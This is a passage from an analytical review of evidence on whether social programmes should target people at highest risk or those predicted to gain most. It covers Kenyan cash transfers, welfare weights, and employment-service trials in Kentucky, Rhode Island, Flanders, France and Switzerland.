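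The other rows are less reliable. For job training, no weight was large enough to favour risk-based targeting with 20% of the data deleted, none was needed with 30%, and none was large enough with 40%. These swings between neighbouring levels of bias have no obvious explanation and are probably noise. Sharma and Wilder's second set of weights, from the simulation that ranked people by their own outcomes, is mostly much higher. In the class-size trial, for example, no weight favoured risk-based targeting at any level of bias. Those figures overstate the case for effect-based targeting because the simulation exaggerates its gains.

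The comparison also leaves out ranking people by predicted effect multiplied by their weight, which an agency with such weights should prefer if it can estimate effects well. If a high-risk pupil counts three times as much as a low-risk one, a gain of 4 points for the high-risk pupil is worth more than a gain of 10 for the low-risk pupil, but a gain of 2 is worth less. Risk-based targeting would choose the high-risk pupil in both cases. So even a strong preference for helping people at high risk doesn't justify ignoring effects, unless the estimates are too poor to use.

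All of these weights apply to improvements in people's outcomes. Sharma and Wilder accept that policymakers who don't judge a programme only by its results may have good reason to target vulnerability directly.

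## Cash transfers in Kenya and the claims of the worst-off

Anti-poverty programmes usually put the poorest households first, partly in the belief that help does most for them. Grosh, Leite and colleagues (2022) make this argument in *Revisiting Targeting in Social Assistance*, a World Bank book. Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues (2025) tested the belief with a trial of cash grants in Kenya, reported in *Targeting Impact versus Deprivation* in the *American Economic Review*. They found that the poorest households were mostly not the ones that gained most, and concluded that targeting by deprivation alone is unattractive unless the decision-maker has "extremely redistributive" preferences. The figures here are from their December 2022 working paper, Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues (2022).

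### The grants and the two predictions

The trial covered 653 villages in Siaya County, a poor rural area in western Kenya. GiveDirectly, a charity that Niehaus co-founded, counted households as eligible if they had a thatched roof instead of a metal one, as 35–40% did. A lottery decided which villages would receive transfers. Each eligible household in those villages received about $1,000, three quarters of what an average household spent in a year. The money came by mobile phone in three payments over eight months. Eligible households in the other villages got nothing.

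Haushofer and colleagues analysed 4,749 eligible households, using 16 characteristics from a survey before the grants, such as household size, livestock ownership and whether the household had an elderly member. Governments use similar lists in proxy means tests, which estimate poverty from visible characteristics because incomes are hard to verify. A random forest predicted what each household would consume per person without a grant, which serves as a risk score. A causal forest used the same characteristics to predict how much the grant would raise the household's total consumption. Interviewers returned between 9 and 31 months after the payments were due to start, and a lottery set the timing for each village, so the models could average both predictions over nearly two years.

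They then compared the half of eligible households with the lowest predicted consumption per person with the half that had the largest predicted effects. The models that classified a household never used that household's own outcome. If deprivation and effects were unrelated, half of each group would also belong to the other. The overlap was 26% for consumption.

The table gives results for consumption and two other outcomes, in dollars adjusted for Kenyan prices. The grant was worth $1,871 in these dollars. Outcomes without the grant are per person, but effects are per household.

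| | Consumption | Assets | Income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the grant, most deprived half | 503 | 53 | 170 |
| Without the grant, half with the largest effects | 911 | 336 | 323 |
| Effect on the most deprived half | 247 | 154 | 79 |
| Effect on the half with the largest effects | 405 | 188 | 94 |
| Overlap between the two halves | 26% | 26% | 45% |

A grant to the half with the largest effects raised consumption by 64% more than a grant to the most deprived half, but it went to people who were already consuming much more. The evidence for this trade-off is reasonably good for consumption. A test clearly rejected the hypothesis that the grant affected everyone equally, although the researchers' preferred 95% confidence interval for the $159 difference just includes zero. The evidence is weak for assets and income, where the differences were small compared with their margins of error and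 the same test gave p-values of 0.53 and 0.38.

Haushofer, Miguel and colleagues (2017) named the outcomes in a public plan, *GE Effects of Cash Transfers*, before estimating any effects, so they can't have picked the outcomes to suit the conclusion. They did change how they chose the 16 characteristics, because the plan's method turned out to be poorly defined, but a data-driven choice gave similar results.

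Household size was by far the best predictor of both deprivation and the grant's effects. Larger households consumed more per person without the grant and gained more from it, perhaps because they can share costs or spare one adult for a risky venture. Households headed by young or old people were more likely to be deprived, while those headed by middle-aged people were more likely to have large gains. The same households tended to gain on all three outcomes, so the larger rise in consumption doesn't seem to have come from saving less.

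### Food, time and neighbours

There is no trade-off on one measure of food security, an index based on how many days in the past week family members skipped meals or went short in similar ways. The most deprived half and the half with the largest effects gained equally on this index. But the total value of the food a household consumed rose about twice as much in the half with the largest effects as in the most deprived half.

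Household size explains the disagreement. Every household got the same sum, so larger households got less per person. If a grant adds $60 of food in a household of two and $120 in a household of six, the larger household gains more in total but less per person. Haushofer and colleagues rightly use the total to add up food, because it counts every member's gain and each grant costs the same. An agency mainly concerned with hunger could still reasonably measure how many people stop skipping meals, and by that measure it would lose nothing by targeting the most deprived.

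The time horizon made less difference. Effects shrank somewhat over the follow-up period, but in every quarter the households that would have been relatively well off even without the grant tended to gain more from it. The trial can't show whether this pattern lasts beyond about two years.

The grants also helped people who didn't get them. An earlier analysis of the same trial estimated that each dollar transferred raised local economic activity by about $2.50. This would matter for targeting if some recipients' spending helped their neighbours more than others' did, but the trial was too small to measure that. Haushofer and colleagues could only test whether some kinds of household gain more than others from their neighbours' grants, and they found no clear evidence of it.

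Other programmes may not show the same pattern. Haushofer and colleagues cite Patrick Premand and Pascale Schnitzer's 2021 study of cash transfers in Niger, which found no sign of a trade-off. They also note that the Kenyan villages were fairly equal, with most households owning land, and that the gains from reaching the poorest could be larger where inequality is greater.

### How much more a poor household's gain must count

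A welfare weight is how much a gain to one person counts relative to the same gain to another. Suppose a grant would raise a poor household's consumption by 60 and a less poor household's by 100. If the poor household's gains count 1.5 times as much, its gain is worth 90 and the other household should get the grant. If they count twice as much, its gain is worth 120 and the poor household should come first. The poor household takes priority once its gains count more than 100/60, or about 1.67, times as much. In general, the household that gains less should come first when the ratio of its weight to the other household's exceeds the ratio of the other household's gain to its own.

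In Kenya, the gain in consumption is 405/247, or 1.64, times as large for the half with the largest effects as for the most deprived half. Weights are often made inversely proportional to consumption, so that a 1% rise counts the same for everyone. An average member of the most deprived half would then count 911/503, or 1.81, times as much as an average member of the half with the largest effects. On these averages, the most deprived half comes out slightly ahead, and few people would call that weight extreme. The break-even weight of 1.64 is also lower than those in Sharma and Wilder's class-size trial, which ranged from about 2 to 12.

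Haushofer and colleagues reach a different answer by valuing each household's gain separately. They use the function

W(y) = (1 − e^(−αy)) / α,

where y is consumption per person. A small gain to someone consuming y then has a weight of e^(−αy), so a larger α favours the poor. In their calculations, the half with the largest effects remains the better choice until α reaches 0.010 to 0.012, depending on the outcome. They convey how strong a preference this is by treating α as an attitude to risk. Someone with an α of 0.012 would accept $36 for certain in place of an even chance of $0 or $100, whereas laboratory estimates from Nairobi average about 0.001, which implies accepting $49.

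However, the meaning of α depends on the unit in which consumption is measured. Applied to yearly consumption, an α of 0.012 makes a dollar for someone consuming 503 count about 130 times as much as a dollar for someone consuming 911, far more than the 1.64 implied by the averages. Applied to monthly consumption, the same α gives a weight of 1.5, which fits the results much better. On that reading, the preferences that favour the most deprived half would be quite ordinary. The trade-off itself doesn't depend on α, but the claim that only strongly redistributive preferences justify targeting the poorest looks much less secure.

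An agency that ranked households by weighted gain would choose some from both the more deprived half and the less deprived half. At the highest α that Haushofer and colleagues considered, 0.015, the more deprived half would receive 36% of the grants if the outcome were consumption, 51% if assets and 59% if income.

### Why simpler models gave a different picture

Haushofer and colleagues warn in the working paper's abstract that a decision-maker using simpler prediction models "could reach divergent conclusions". They tried ordinary regression and LASSO, a form of regression that shrinks unhelpful coefficients to zero. Using each model, they predicted households' consumption with and without the grant, subtracted the second from the first, and chose the half of households with the largest weighted gains at α = 0.001.

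| Consumption, in dollars | Causal forest | LASSO | Ordinary regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted effect in the chosen half | 325 | 498 | 816 |
| Effect estimated from the trial | 443 | 355 | 354 |
| Consumption per person without the grant | 882 | 795 | 764 |

Ordinary regression predicted more than twice the gain that its chosen households actually got. Part of the reason is that an error in predicting consumption without the grant affects both scores. If untreated households of some kind happened to have a bad year, the model would underestimate what such households consume without the grant and overestimate how much the grant adds. The poorest households then seem to gain most even if they don't. An agency relying on such a model could conclude that there is no trade-off between helping the poorest households and helping those that gain most.

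The causal forest instead understated the gain by about a quarter. The households it chose still gained more than those chosen by either regression, but they were also better off to begin with. An agency that counted gains to the regression's poorer group 1.25 times as much would have valued the two choices equally.

Although regression is a familiar method, the Kenyan regressions were complex. They included a term for every pair of characteristics and so had well over a hundred coefficients to estimate. The simple model that did better than a causal forest in the New York student-aid trial estimated only three numbers, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

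### Arguments for putting the worst-off first

Many people think that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, which philosophers call prioritarianism. Welfare weights express this view, so prioritarianism supports ranking by deprivation alone only if the weights are so steep that the size of the gain hardly matters. An agency with such weights would rather raise the poorest household's consumption by one dollar than raise a slightly less poor household's by a thousand. Defenders of strict priority can reply that real choices are rarely so lopsided. In Kenya, for example, the most deprived half gained less than the others but still gained a lot.

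Haushofer and colleagues suggest that households might agree to maximise total weighted welfare if they had to choose a rule before knowing their own circumstances. Each would accept some risk of being passed over in return for a larger expected gain. But real households already know their circumstances. A neighbour's larger gain does not compensate a widow who gets nothing, and a measure of how people gamble with their own money probably cannot determine how much her loss should count against that gain.

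Someone might instead argue that all eligible households have an equal claim to public help, which should not shrink because a household has few working adults. Effect-based targeting violates this principle, but so does giving grants only to the poorest half. A lottery is more consistent with it, and in Kenya a lottery among eligible households would have raised consumption by an average of $310 per grant, against $247 for grants to the most deprived half. Smaller grants for everyone would also be consistent with it. Putting the worst-off first requires the further premise that claims grow with need, which again raises the question of how much they grow.

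Officials also have to defend their choices in public. Neighbours can often see that a household is poor and may accept that it comes first. They might be less willing to accept that a better-off family got $1,000 because an algorithm predicted it would gain more from the money. Haushofer and colleagues hope that voters will instead support programmes that achieve more, although they admit that machine learning is hard to explain to the public. Their trial did not test either of these reactions. Proxy means tests are hardly transparent either, and an agency could use a policy tree to make an effect-based rule easier to read.

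A further objection is that a small estimated effect may reflect discrimination or the kind of support given. Households headed by widows and those with few working-age adults seem to have gained less from the Kenyan grants. Haushofer and colleagues warn that people who face discrimination may be less able to benefit from help, in which case targeting by effect would deepen the inequality. The estimate also covers only one programme at one size, and a household that can do little with a single grant might do well with several years of support.

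Their answer is to offer such households a different kind of help instead of giving up on them. Jonathan Morduch made a similar argument in 1999 about poor people who gain little from microcredit. An agency could target cash at those who gain most from it and spend other money on removing whatever limits the gains of the rest. This is a good answer if the second programme exists. If it doesn't, the agency is using people's disadvantages as a reason to leave them out, and a promise of more suitable help later does little for them. It then has reason to give these groups extra weight or reserve some places for them.

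### Equal access for different groups

Some researchers build such concerns into the targeting rule. In *Fairness-Aware and Interpretable Policy Learning*, Bearth, Lechner and colleagues (2025) aim for equal access, meaning that a person's chance of being sent to each programme should not depend on gender or nationality. An equal-outcomes standard would allow unequal access if it brought the groups' results closer together.

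Leaving gender and nationality out of the rule doesn't achieve equal access, because they are correlated with characteristics the rule does use, such as past earnings. Bearth and colleagues therefore replace each characteristic with the person's rank within their own group, for example among foreign women. A policy tree might then send the lowest-earning third of each group to vocational courses. To keep the tree readable, they translate the ranks back into ages and earnings, with different thresholds for each group.

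They tested the method on records of 64,262 people in German-speaking Switzerland who registered as unemployed in 2003. The trees assigned people to one of five kinds of programme or to no programme, based on age, past earnings and whether they had a degree. The last column of the table shows how strongly assignments were associated with gender and nationality, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Rule | Predicted months in work, out of 31 | Association |
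|---|---|---|
| Tree that can use gender and nationality | 17.91 | 0.46 |
| Tree that leaves them out | 17.88 | 0.27 |
| Tree adjusted for fairness | 17.88 | 0.09 |
| Computer courses for everyone | 17.87 | 0 |

The adjustment reduced time in work by 0.025 months per person (less than a day) relative to the unrestricted tree, but did not reduce it relative to the tree that left out gender and nationality. Some jobseekers gained from the change and others lost, mainly among people with weaker ties to the labour market.

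The small loss from fairness is weak evidence of what the loss would be elsewhere, because even the best tree did only 0.04 months better than sending everyone to a computer course. Places were also unlimited. The adjusted tree sent 87% of people to computer courses, while caseworkers had sent 1.4%. If places were scarce and groups gained very different amounts, equal access could lead to a large loss.

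The adjustment didn't fully achieve equal access either. It equalises each characteristic separately, so combinations can still differ between groups. The caseworkers' actual decisions had an association of 0.07, slightly lower than the adjusted tree's. Equal access between groups also does not put the worst-off first, because a rule could treat Swiss and foreign jobseekers alike while passing over the most disadvantaged in both groups. Bearth and colleagues acknowledge that equal access can also be the wrong aim, for example with courses in the local language, which native speakers don't need.

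### Protecting the worst-off quarter

Burgh and Melo (2026), in *Risk-Averse Welfare Maximization via Marginal Treatment Effects*, deal with the worst-off more directly. They borrow a measure from finance and judge a policy by the average outcome among the worst-off share of people, such as the lowest quarter. Gains count only up to the cut-off at the top of that group. If the cut-off is a wage of $4 an hour, raising someone from $3 to $6 counts as a gain of $1, and raising someone from $5 to $8 counts for nothing. The rule still requires estimates of treatment effects, because giving a place to a poor person who gains nothing doesn't raise the average.

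They applied this to data on 3,010 young American men, asking which half should get subsidies to complete college. Because men choose college partly for reasons missing from the data, they compared men who grew up near a college with men who didn't. Changing the goal from the highest average predicted wage to the best result for the worst-off quarter lowered the overall average by about 7% and raised the average for the worst-off quarter by about 19%. The share of Black men offered a subsidy rose from 83% to nearly 100%, and the share of other men fell from 40% to 35%, although race was not part of the objective.

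These percentages illustrate the method better than they predict the effects of a real policy. Living near a college only weakly influenced who completed college, and the analysis uses an estimate that college roughly quadruples wages, which is hard to believe. The setting was also favourable, because Black men had both the lowest predicted wages without college and the largest estimated gains. When Burgh and Melo repeated the exercise with 9,872 adults from the Job Training Partnership Act trial, concern for the worst-off changed the choices very little.

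Protecting the worst-off also takes more data. The bound on regret, which again shrinks with the square root of the sample size, is four times as large for the worst-off quarter as for the average, so an agency would need about sixteen times as many people to get the same guarantee. The extra data would mostly help with estimating who gains. When Burgh and Melo ignored the men's own choices about college, their estimates of wages without college hardly changed (the two versions had a correlation of 0.88), but the two versions of the estimated gains were almost uncorrelated (0.003).

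## Employment service trials that test whether risk predicts benefit

A 1993 law made profiling compulsory in the United States and created the Worker Profiling and Reemployment Services system. States use characteristics such as industry and past earnings to predict which claimants are likely to use up their unemployment benefits, and claimants who get a place in reemployment services have to take part.

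Most states now meet the requirement through a successor programme called Reemployment Services and Eligibility Assessment (RESEA), which combines job-search help with a check that the claimant still qualifies for benefits. The federal government allocated about $345 million to it in 2025 (Li, Pearson-Merkowitz and Yokum, 2026, *Evaluating the Impact of Rhode Island's Self-Sustaining Reemployment Services and Eligibility Assessment*). Since the 2023 financial year, states have had to either spend at least a quarter of their grants on services backed by strong evidence or be running an experiment on their own programme.

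### Kentucky's lottery among tied claimants

Black and colleagues (*American Economic Review*, 2003) used lotteries in Kentucky's system to test whether the claimants at highest risk gained most. The state predicted how long each claimant would draw benefits and converted the prediction into a score from 1 to 20. Each week, a local office filled its places from the highest score down, drawing lots when more claimants shared a score than it had places left.

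Suppose an office has ten places, seven claimants with scores of 17 or more, and eight with a score of 16. The seven get places, and the eight draw lots for the other three. The three winners and five losers have the same score and registered at the same office in the same week, so comparing them amounts to a small randomised trial. Black and colleagues combined the lotteries held between October 1994 and June 1996, which involved about 2,000 claimants.

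On average, the winners drew benefits for 2.2 fewer weeks, received $143 less in benefits and later earned over $1,000 more. Most of the effect came from claimants who left the benefit rolls early, around the time they learned they would have to attend. Predicted duration was generally unrelated to the size of the effect.

If risk and effect are unrelated, targeting by risk achieves the same total gain as assigning places by lottery. An office that cares about need can then serve the people at highest risk first without reducing that gain. But the risk score doesn't help the office find the people who would gain most, which was the original reason for targeting.

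A lottery at the margin is well suited to deciding whether to add places. If the office in the example got an eleventh place, it would go to one of the five losers, and the average effect in the lottery directly estimates what that place would achieve. The lottery provides no evidence about claimants whose scores were always high enough for a place or always too low.

The Kentucky study is also a weak test of how effects vary with risk. The cut-off moved from week to week and differed between offices, so Kentucky held lotteries at many different scores. But a low cut-off usually means a quiet week or an office with many places, so comparing high and low scores also means comparing different offices and seasons. The sample was also small for this purpose. If weeks on benefit have a standard deviation of 12, and 2,000 claimants are divided into quarters by score, the difference between two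 quarters' effects has a standard error of about 1.5 weeks. If the programme had shortened time on benefit by one week for one quarter of claimants and three weeks for another, the study would probably have missed the difference.

### Rhode Island's lottery among new claimants

Rhode Island selected people at random from nearly all its new claimants, whatever their risk. From February 2022 to September 2023, it chose about 150 a week, later 135, from those due their first benefit payment. It sent each one a letter requiring them to arrange a meeting with a job coach within 18 days. The state could suspend the benefits of claimants who neither met a coach nor reported a date for returning to work. At the meeting, usually online, the coach checked that the claimant was eligible, assessed their skills and advised them on their job search and CV. Claimants also had to hand in a 30-day record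 of their job search at a second meeting.

Li and colleagues compared 11,700 selected claimants with 11,849 others, only five of whom asked for the service anyway. Selection raised annualised wages by $1,153 and re-employment by 1.5 percentage points, and it shortened time on benefit by nearly two weeks. Most of the gains in wages and employment appeared within two quarters and lasted at least another year. Li and colleagues estimate that the state saved $2.64 for each dollar it spent.

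People count as re-employed here if they had wages in at least two quarters of the four-quarter period that began three to six months after the lottery. The wage measure is double the total wages from the best two of those quarters, with people without wages counted as zero, so part of the $1,153 comes from more people having work. If those additional workers earned $40,000 a year, they would account for about $600 of it. The rest would have to come from higher pay or steadier work.

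The state's records cover only Rhode Island employers, so they omit the wages of claimants who find jobs across the border in Massachusetts. Li and colleagues expect this to make their estimates too low. The estimates could also be too high, because the programme selected about half of all new claimants in a small state, and some of the jobs these claimants found might otherwise have gone to claimants in the control group.

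The analysis also had to account for the week of the lottery, because the state selected a larger share of claimants in weeks when fewer people applied. Suppose 200 people claim in one week and 400 in another, and the state selects 150 each week. If 60% of the first group and 50% of the second would find work without help, then across both weeks 55% of the selected claimants would do so, compared with 52% of the rest. A programme with no effect would therefore appear to raise employment by 3 points, twice the effect that Li and colleagues found. They avoid this problem by comparing claimants within each week and then averaging across weeks, and they point out that several earlier trials of job programmes did not adjust for it.

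An exploratory analysis used a causal forest to estimate who gained most. The estimated effect on wages was positive for everyone and particularly large for older and lower-paid workers. Older workers often take longer to find a job, so the people at higher risk in Rhode Island may also have benefited more. But age and past pay are only rough substitutes for a risk score. The estimates are also averages over similar workers, so some individuals could still have been harmed.

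Even this trial is small for ranking people by how much the treatment affects their employment. If about half of claimants found work, the 1.5-point average effect would have a standard error of about 0.65 points. With claimants divided into quarters by age or risk, the difference between two quarters' effects would have a standard error of about 1.8 points, larger than the average effect.

### Counselling in Flanders

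The clearest evidence against targeting by risk in an employment service comes from Flanders. In *At-Risk or Responsive?*, Spinnewijn and co-authors (2026) studied job search counselling using records from the Flemish public employment service. Counselling raised employment on average, but its effect fell sharply as predicted risk rose. A notice from STICERD, a research centre at the London School of Economics, describes the effect as small for people at greatest risk of long-term unemployment (*VOXEU Column by Johannes Spinnewijn and co-authors*, 2026).

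Their study used three regression discontinuity designs rather than randomisation. These designs compare people just on either side of an administrative cut-off. If an office counsels everyone who scores below 35 and nobody who scores above it, people at 34 and 36 should be nearly identical apart from the counselling, so a jump in employment at the cut-off can be attributed to the counselling. The method works only if people can't manipulate which side they are on, and it estimates effects only for people near the cut-off. If the cut-off is in the risk score, the analyst therefore learns little about people with much higher or lower risk, but people near a cut-off in something else, such as time since registration, can have any risk score.

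Simply comparing counselled and uncounselled jobseekers would probably have been misleading. Ernst, Mueller and Spinnewijn (2024), in *Risk scores for long-term unemployment and the assignment to job search*, found that the algorithm assigned only a small fraction of people to counselling in Flanders. Most counselling places depended on jobseekers' own choices or counsellors' decisions. Counsellors also seemed to know things about people's job prospects that the score missed, and unrecorded information of this kind violates unconfoundedness.

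The fixed-push model predicts the Flemish result if most people whom counselling reaches are below the peak of the inverted U.

### Combining risk with responsiveness

In Spinnewijn and colleagues' model, the important quantity is the ratio of the predicted effect on a person's chance of finding a job to the predicted chance itself. They do not recommend simply choosing the people whose chance rises most.

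A simple case shows why dividing by that chance makes sense. Suppose a jobseeker has the same chance p of finding work every month, so they can expect to be unemployed for 1/p months. Counselling raises the chance by τ for one month only. With probability τ, it produces a job that the person would otherwise have spent another 1/p months looking for, on average. The expected saving is therefore

τ × (1/p) = τ/p months of unemployment.

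The table applies this to three invented jobseekers.

| Monthly chance of finding work | Increase from counselling, for one month | Expected months out of work without counselling | Months saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 points | 5 | 0.2 |
| 5% | 2 points | 20 | 0.4 |
| 3% | 0.3 points | 33 | 0.1 |

Targeting by risk would choose the third person, and targeting by the effect on this month's chance of work would choose the first. The ratio rule would choose the second, who responds less to counselling than the first but would be out of work four times as long without it. In this simple case, the ratio rule also targets by effect, but it uses the effect on total time out of work rather than on this month's chance of work. Risk enters the calculation because it determines how much unemployment an early job prevents.

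Spinnewijn and colleagues calculate that rules combining risk and responsiveness would achieve nearly three times the welfare gain of random assignment, while targeting by risk scores alone would do worse than random assignment. They base this on a model fitted to the Flemish data, and no office has yet tried the rules. The nearly threefold gain therefore depends on the model's assumptions and on how well an office could predict effects for new jobseekers. The conclusion that risk scores do worse than random assignment is better supported, because it follows more directly from the sharp fall in the effect as risk rises.

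They also asked when to offer counselling, and found no sign that a given person benefits less from it after a longer time out of work. But the people still unemployed after several months have worse prospects and benefit less on average, because those who find work quickly have left the group.

Suppose 100 jobseekers have a 20% monthly chance of finding work, which counselling would raise by 4 percentage points, and another 100 have a 5% chance, which it would raise by 1 point. The average effect on the monthly chance is 2.5 points at the start. After six months without counselling, about 26 of the first group and 74 of the second are still unemployed, so the average effect has fallen to 1.8 points, although nobody has become less responsive. But waiting also means the office no longer uses places on people who would soon have found work anyway. Without counselling, the average time people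 can expect to remain out of work is 12.5 months at the start and 16 months for those still unemployed after six months. In this example the two changes cancel out, and a month of counselling saves 0.2 months out of work whenever the office provides it, but with other numbers either change could be larger.

### Messages matched to mistaken beliefs in France

An office can also choose help according to what seems to be holding a person back. Crépon, Frot and Gaillac (2026), in *Targeting Support Using Job Seekers' Biases*, ran an experiment on this with the French employment service, France Travail, involving 52,465 jobseekers. They started from surveys that asked jobseekers how likely they were to find work within one month, three months and so on, how likely they were to get an offer if they searched for 10, 20 or 30 hours a week, and what wage they would accept.

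Comparing the answers with later employment records shows who is too pessimistic. If someone gave themselves a 30% chance of finding a job but 60% of people like them found one, their estimate was probably too low. Their own outcome is not enough to show this, because they may have found a job by luck. Crépon and colleagues trained models on earlier surveys to predict such errors, and used the predictions to sort jobseekers in the experiment. A risk score would put a pessimist with a 60% chance of finding work near the back of the queue, even though encouragement might help them a lot.

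The trial tested two kinds of message. One suggested occupations close to the person's preferred one, which is common advice on job search websites. The other, designed for pessimists, encouraged them to search harder and aim for better pay in the occupations they were already considering, and told them what wages were attainable. It increased search by 0.9 hours a week and raised the lowest wage people would accept by 1.9%. Among those who had been searching little, it raised re-employment by 2.9 percentage points. Among those with low wage demands, it raised the chance of taking a job that paid more than their original minimum by 5.3 percentage points.

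The occupational suggestions led jobseekers with accurate or favourable beliefs, the group they were designed for, to send 11% more applications to advertised vacancies, but these jobseekers were not measurably more likely to find work. Pessimists mostly ignored the suggested occupations, yet their re-employment improved, apparently because they approached more employers on their own initiative. More of their jobs were on fixed-term contracts. The diagnosis therefore predicted who would apply for the suggested jobs but not who would find work. Offering the suggestions only to the intended group would have excluded the pessimists, who did benefit.

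The experiment still gives a good reason to check whom a message suits. Crépon and colleagues contrast their results with a German experiment in which Altmann and co-authors gave jobseekers information on wages. Those jobseekers demanded higher pay and took longer to find work. Crépon and colleagues think their own message didn't have this effect partly because it went to people whose wage demands were below the benchmark, and partly because it also encouraged them to search more. Encouragement could harm jobseekers who are already too hopeful, and Harmon, Mahlstedt and Rasmussen note that unemployed people often overestimate their chances.

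### Why the studies disagree

The Kentucky and Flemish results may differ partly because they concern different outcomes. In Kentucky, the effect was flat across risk levels for outcomes that included weeks on benefit, while in Flanders the effect on employment declined as risk rose. In the example of the two groups of 100 jobseekers, counselling shortens unemployment by 0.2 months for everyone, but its effect on the monthly chance of finding work is four times as large for those with better prospects. An analyst would find no relationship between risk and the effect on time out of work, but a steep one between risk and the effect on the chance of finding a job. Both results could therefore be right even if counselling worked in much the same way in both places.

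The studies also cover different people. American claimants have worked recently, and their regular benefits usually last at most 26 weeks. Belgium had no time limit on unemployment benefits until a recent reform, according to The Brussels Times' *Belgium's benefits cap for long-term unemployed is discriminatory, Constitutional Court rules* (2026). The highest-risk group in Flanders may therefore include people much further from work than the highest-risk claimants in Kentucky.

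#### Threats

The American programmes combine help with a threat to stop benefits, and the threat may account for much of their effect. In Rhode Island, about 31% of the selected claimants never attended the required meeting. Many claimants seem to have responded to the letter by reporting a date for returning to work. If only the meeting mattered, dividing the 1.5-point effect by the 69% who attended would give a 2.2-point increase in employment among those who attended. Li and colleagues avoid relying on this calculation because the letter alone may have prompted some people to search harder or accept a job sooner.

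Threats probably work best on people who could find a job fairly soon if they tried harder, so the effect would be smaller for those at highest risk. The Rhode Island results do not fully fit this explanation. Lower-paid workers were less likely to attend the meeting, yet the causal forest estimated larger wage gains for them. Either the letter affected them strongly, or those who attended gained a lot.

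If the effect comes from the letter rather than the counselling, counselling places are less scarce than they seem, because an office can send letters to everyone. It would still need enough places to make the threat believable. Threats can also do harm that doesn't show up in the number of people leaving benefits. *The Threat of Monitoring Job Search* (2010) examines a Belgian policy of notifying claimants that the authorities would check their job search at least eight months later. The notification moved more people into work, but into worse jobs, and in Wallonia some women switched from unemployment to sickness benefits. The gain in wages suggests that Rhode Island's programme did not, on average, push people into worse jobs.

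#### The kind of help

Information seems to help high-risk jobseekers more than counselling did in Flanders. *Learning about Job Search* reports a German trial of a brochure on job search strategies and the consequences of unemployment. The average effects were mostly insignificant, but among people at increased risk of long-term unemployment, the brochure raised employment and earnings over the following year by about 4%. Targeting by risk would have worked well here, although a brochure is cheap enough to send to everyone.

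*Do the Long-term Unemployed Benefit from Automated Occupational Advice* (Belot, Kircher and Muller, 2026) describes a British trial that gave long-term unemployed people automatic suggestions of other suitable occupations. The working paper reports positive effects on finding a stable job and reaching an earnings threshold, with larger effects for those who had been out of work longer. These people may have run out of openings in their usual occupation, which would make suggestions of other occupations more useful to them than advice to keep trying.

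Even within Flanders, higher-risk jobseekers do not always benefit less. *Is There a Rationale to Contact the Unemployed Right from the Start?* (2016) describes a trial that invited some jobseekers to a compulsory information session in their first month of unemployment and others only after four months. The early session had no significant average effect but appeared very beneficial for people with little education, who usually have worse prospects. This evidence is weaker than that from the later Flemish study because it comes from a subgroup at one office, and subgroup results are often due to chance. Still, it suggests that the decline in effects with risk may be specific to the counselling that Spinnewijn and colleagues studied.

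#### The local labour market

Advice to search harder is of little use where there are few jobs. The Belgian monitoring notification had a smaller effect in Wallonia, the less prosperous region, even though notified workers there also got special counselling. Advice to look for other kinds of work may help more where jobs are scarce. Belot and co-authors found in a Dutch trial that suggesting alternative occupations raised employment, hours and income by 5% to 6% after 18 months among unemployed people in structurally poor labour markets. A high risk score can reflect a shortage of jobs in someone's occupation, which suggesting a different occupation directly addresses.

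The average effects of similar programmes have also varied by place. Li and colleagues cite an American trial of job search assistance that raised earnings in Washington, D.C., but not in Florida, and an evaluation of compulsory eligibility reviews in North Dakota that found no significant effects. Some null results are probably due to small samples. A summary by J-PAL, a research network that promotes randomised trials, reports that counselling and monitoring had no impact in a Dutch trial with 394 people. With half of them counselled and about half finding work, the estimated effect on employment would have a standard error of 5 percentage points, so the trial could easily have missed an effect several times as large as Rhode Island's.

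## Administrative data and simulated reassignment to programmes

Employment services keep records on far more people than any trial has recruited, and the records cover several programmes. Economists have used them to estimate what would have happened if the same jobseekers had been assigned differently among the same programme places.

### Reassigning people on paper

The analyst first estimates the average outcome for each kind of jobseeker under each programme, and with no programme. Because assignment was not random, these estimates require unconfoundedness and overlap. The analyst then applies a new assignment rule to everyone in the records, adds up the predicted outcomes, and compares the total with that under the actual assignment.

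When an office runs several programmes, giving each place to the person who would gain most from it may not produce the largest total gain. Suppose there is one place on a course and one wage subsidy. Ana would gain 6 months of work from the course and 5 from the subsidy, while Ben would gain 5 from the course and 1 from the subsidy. Giving Ana the course and Ben the subsidy adds 7 months in total, while the reverse adds 10.

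People who find work quickly often do so before a caseworker can assign them to a programme. If they all counted as untreated, every programme would look less effective than it is. Analysts therefore give each untreated person a hypothetical start date and leave out anyone who had found a job by then.

### Caseworkers compared with a lottery

*What is the Value Added by Caseworkers?* (Lechner and Smith, 2007) examined whether Swiss caseworkers sent people to the programmes that would help them most. It found that caseworkers did no better than random assignment and a statistical rule would have done better.

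Four later studies repeated the comparison with causal machine learning. In *Heterogeneous Employment Effects of Job Search Programmes* (2018, published in the *Journal of Human Resources* in 2022), Knaus, Lechner and Strittmatter used records of 85,198 people who registered as unemployed in Switzerland in 2003. About 13,000 of them took a job-search course that lasted three weeks on average.

Cockx, Lechner and Bollens (*Priority to unemployed immigrants?*, 2020; published in *Labour Economics* in 2023) studied about 60,000 people in Flanders who lost their jobs between December 2014 and June 2016. Of these, 3,640 took short vocational training, longer vocational training, or orientation training, which helps people choose an occupation.

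In *Active labor market policies for the long-term unemployed*, Goller, Lechner and colleagues (2021) studied 302,626 German welfare recipients, most of them long-term unemployed. The programmes were job-search training, help with obstacles to employment, and private placement services.

The most recent of the four is *From Average Effects to Targeted Assignment* (Mascolo, Bearth and colleagues, 2025), first circulated in 2024. It uses Swiss records from 2004 to 2018 to study 147,558 people who became eligible for benefits in 2014 or early 2015. Over half entered a programme within six months, most often a temporary wage subsidy, which tops up the pay of people who accept a temporary job paying less than their benefits.

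The table shows each study's predictions under different assignment rules. No rule uses more places in any programme than the service actually provided. "Poor prospects first" gives priority to people with a low employability rating from their caseworker (first row), the most past unemployment (second row) or the longest time since their last job (third row).

| Study and measure | Caseworkers | Lottery | Poor prospects first | Best estimated assignment |
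|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knaus and colleagues: months of work gained per participant in the first six months | −0.82 | −0.78 | −0.61 | −0.33 |
| Cockx and colleagues: months in work out of 30, all jobseekers | 16.1 | 16.1 | 16.2 | 16.4 |
| Goller and colleagues: days in work over three years, all jobseekers | 171.3 | 171.3 | 172.0 | 178.2 |
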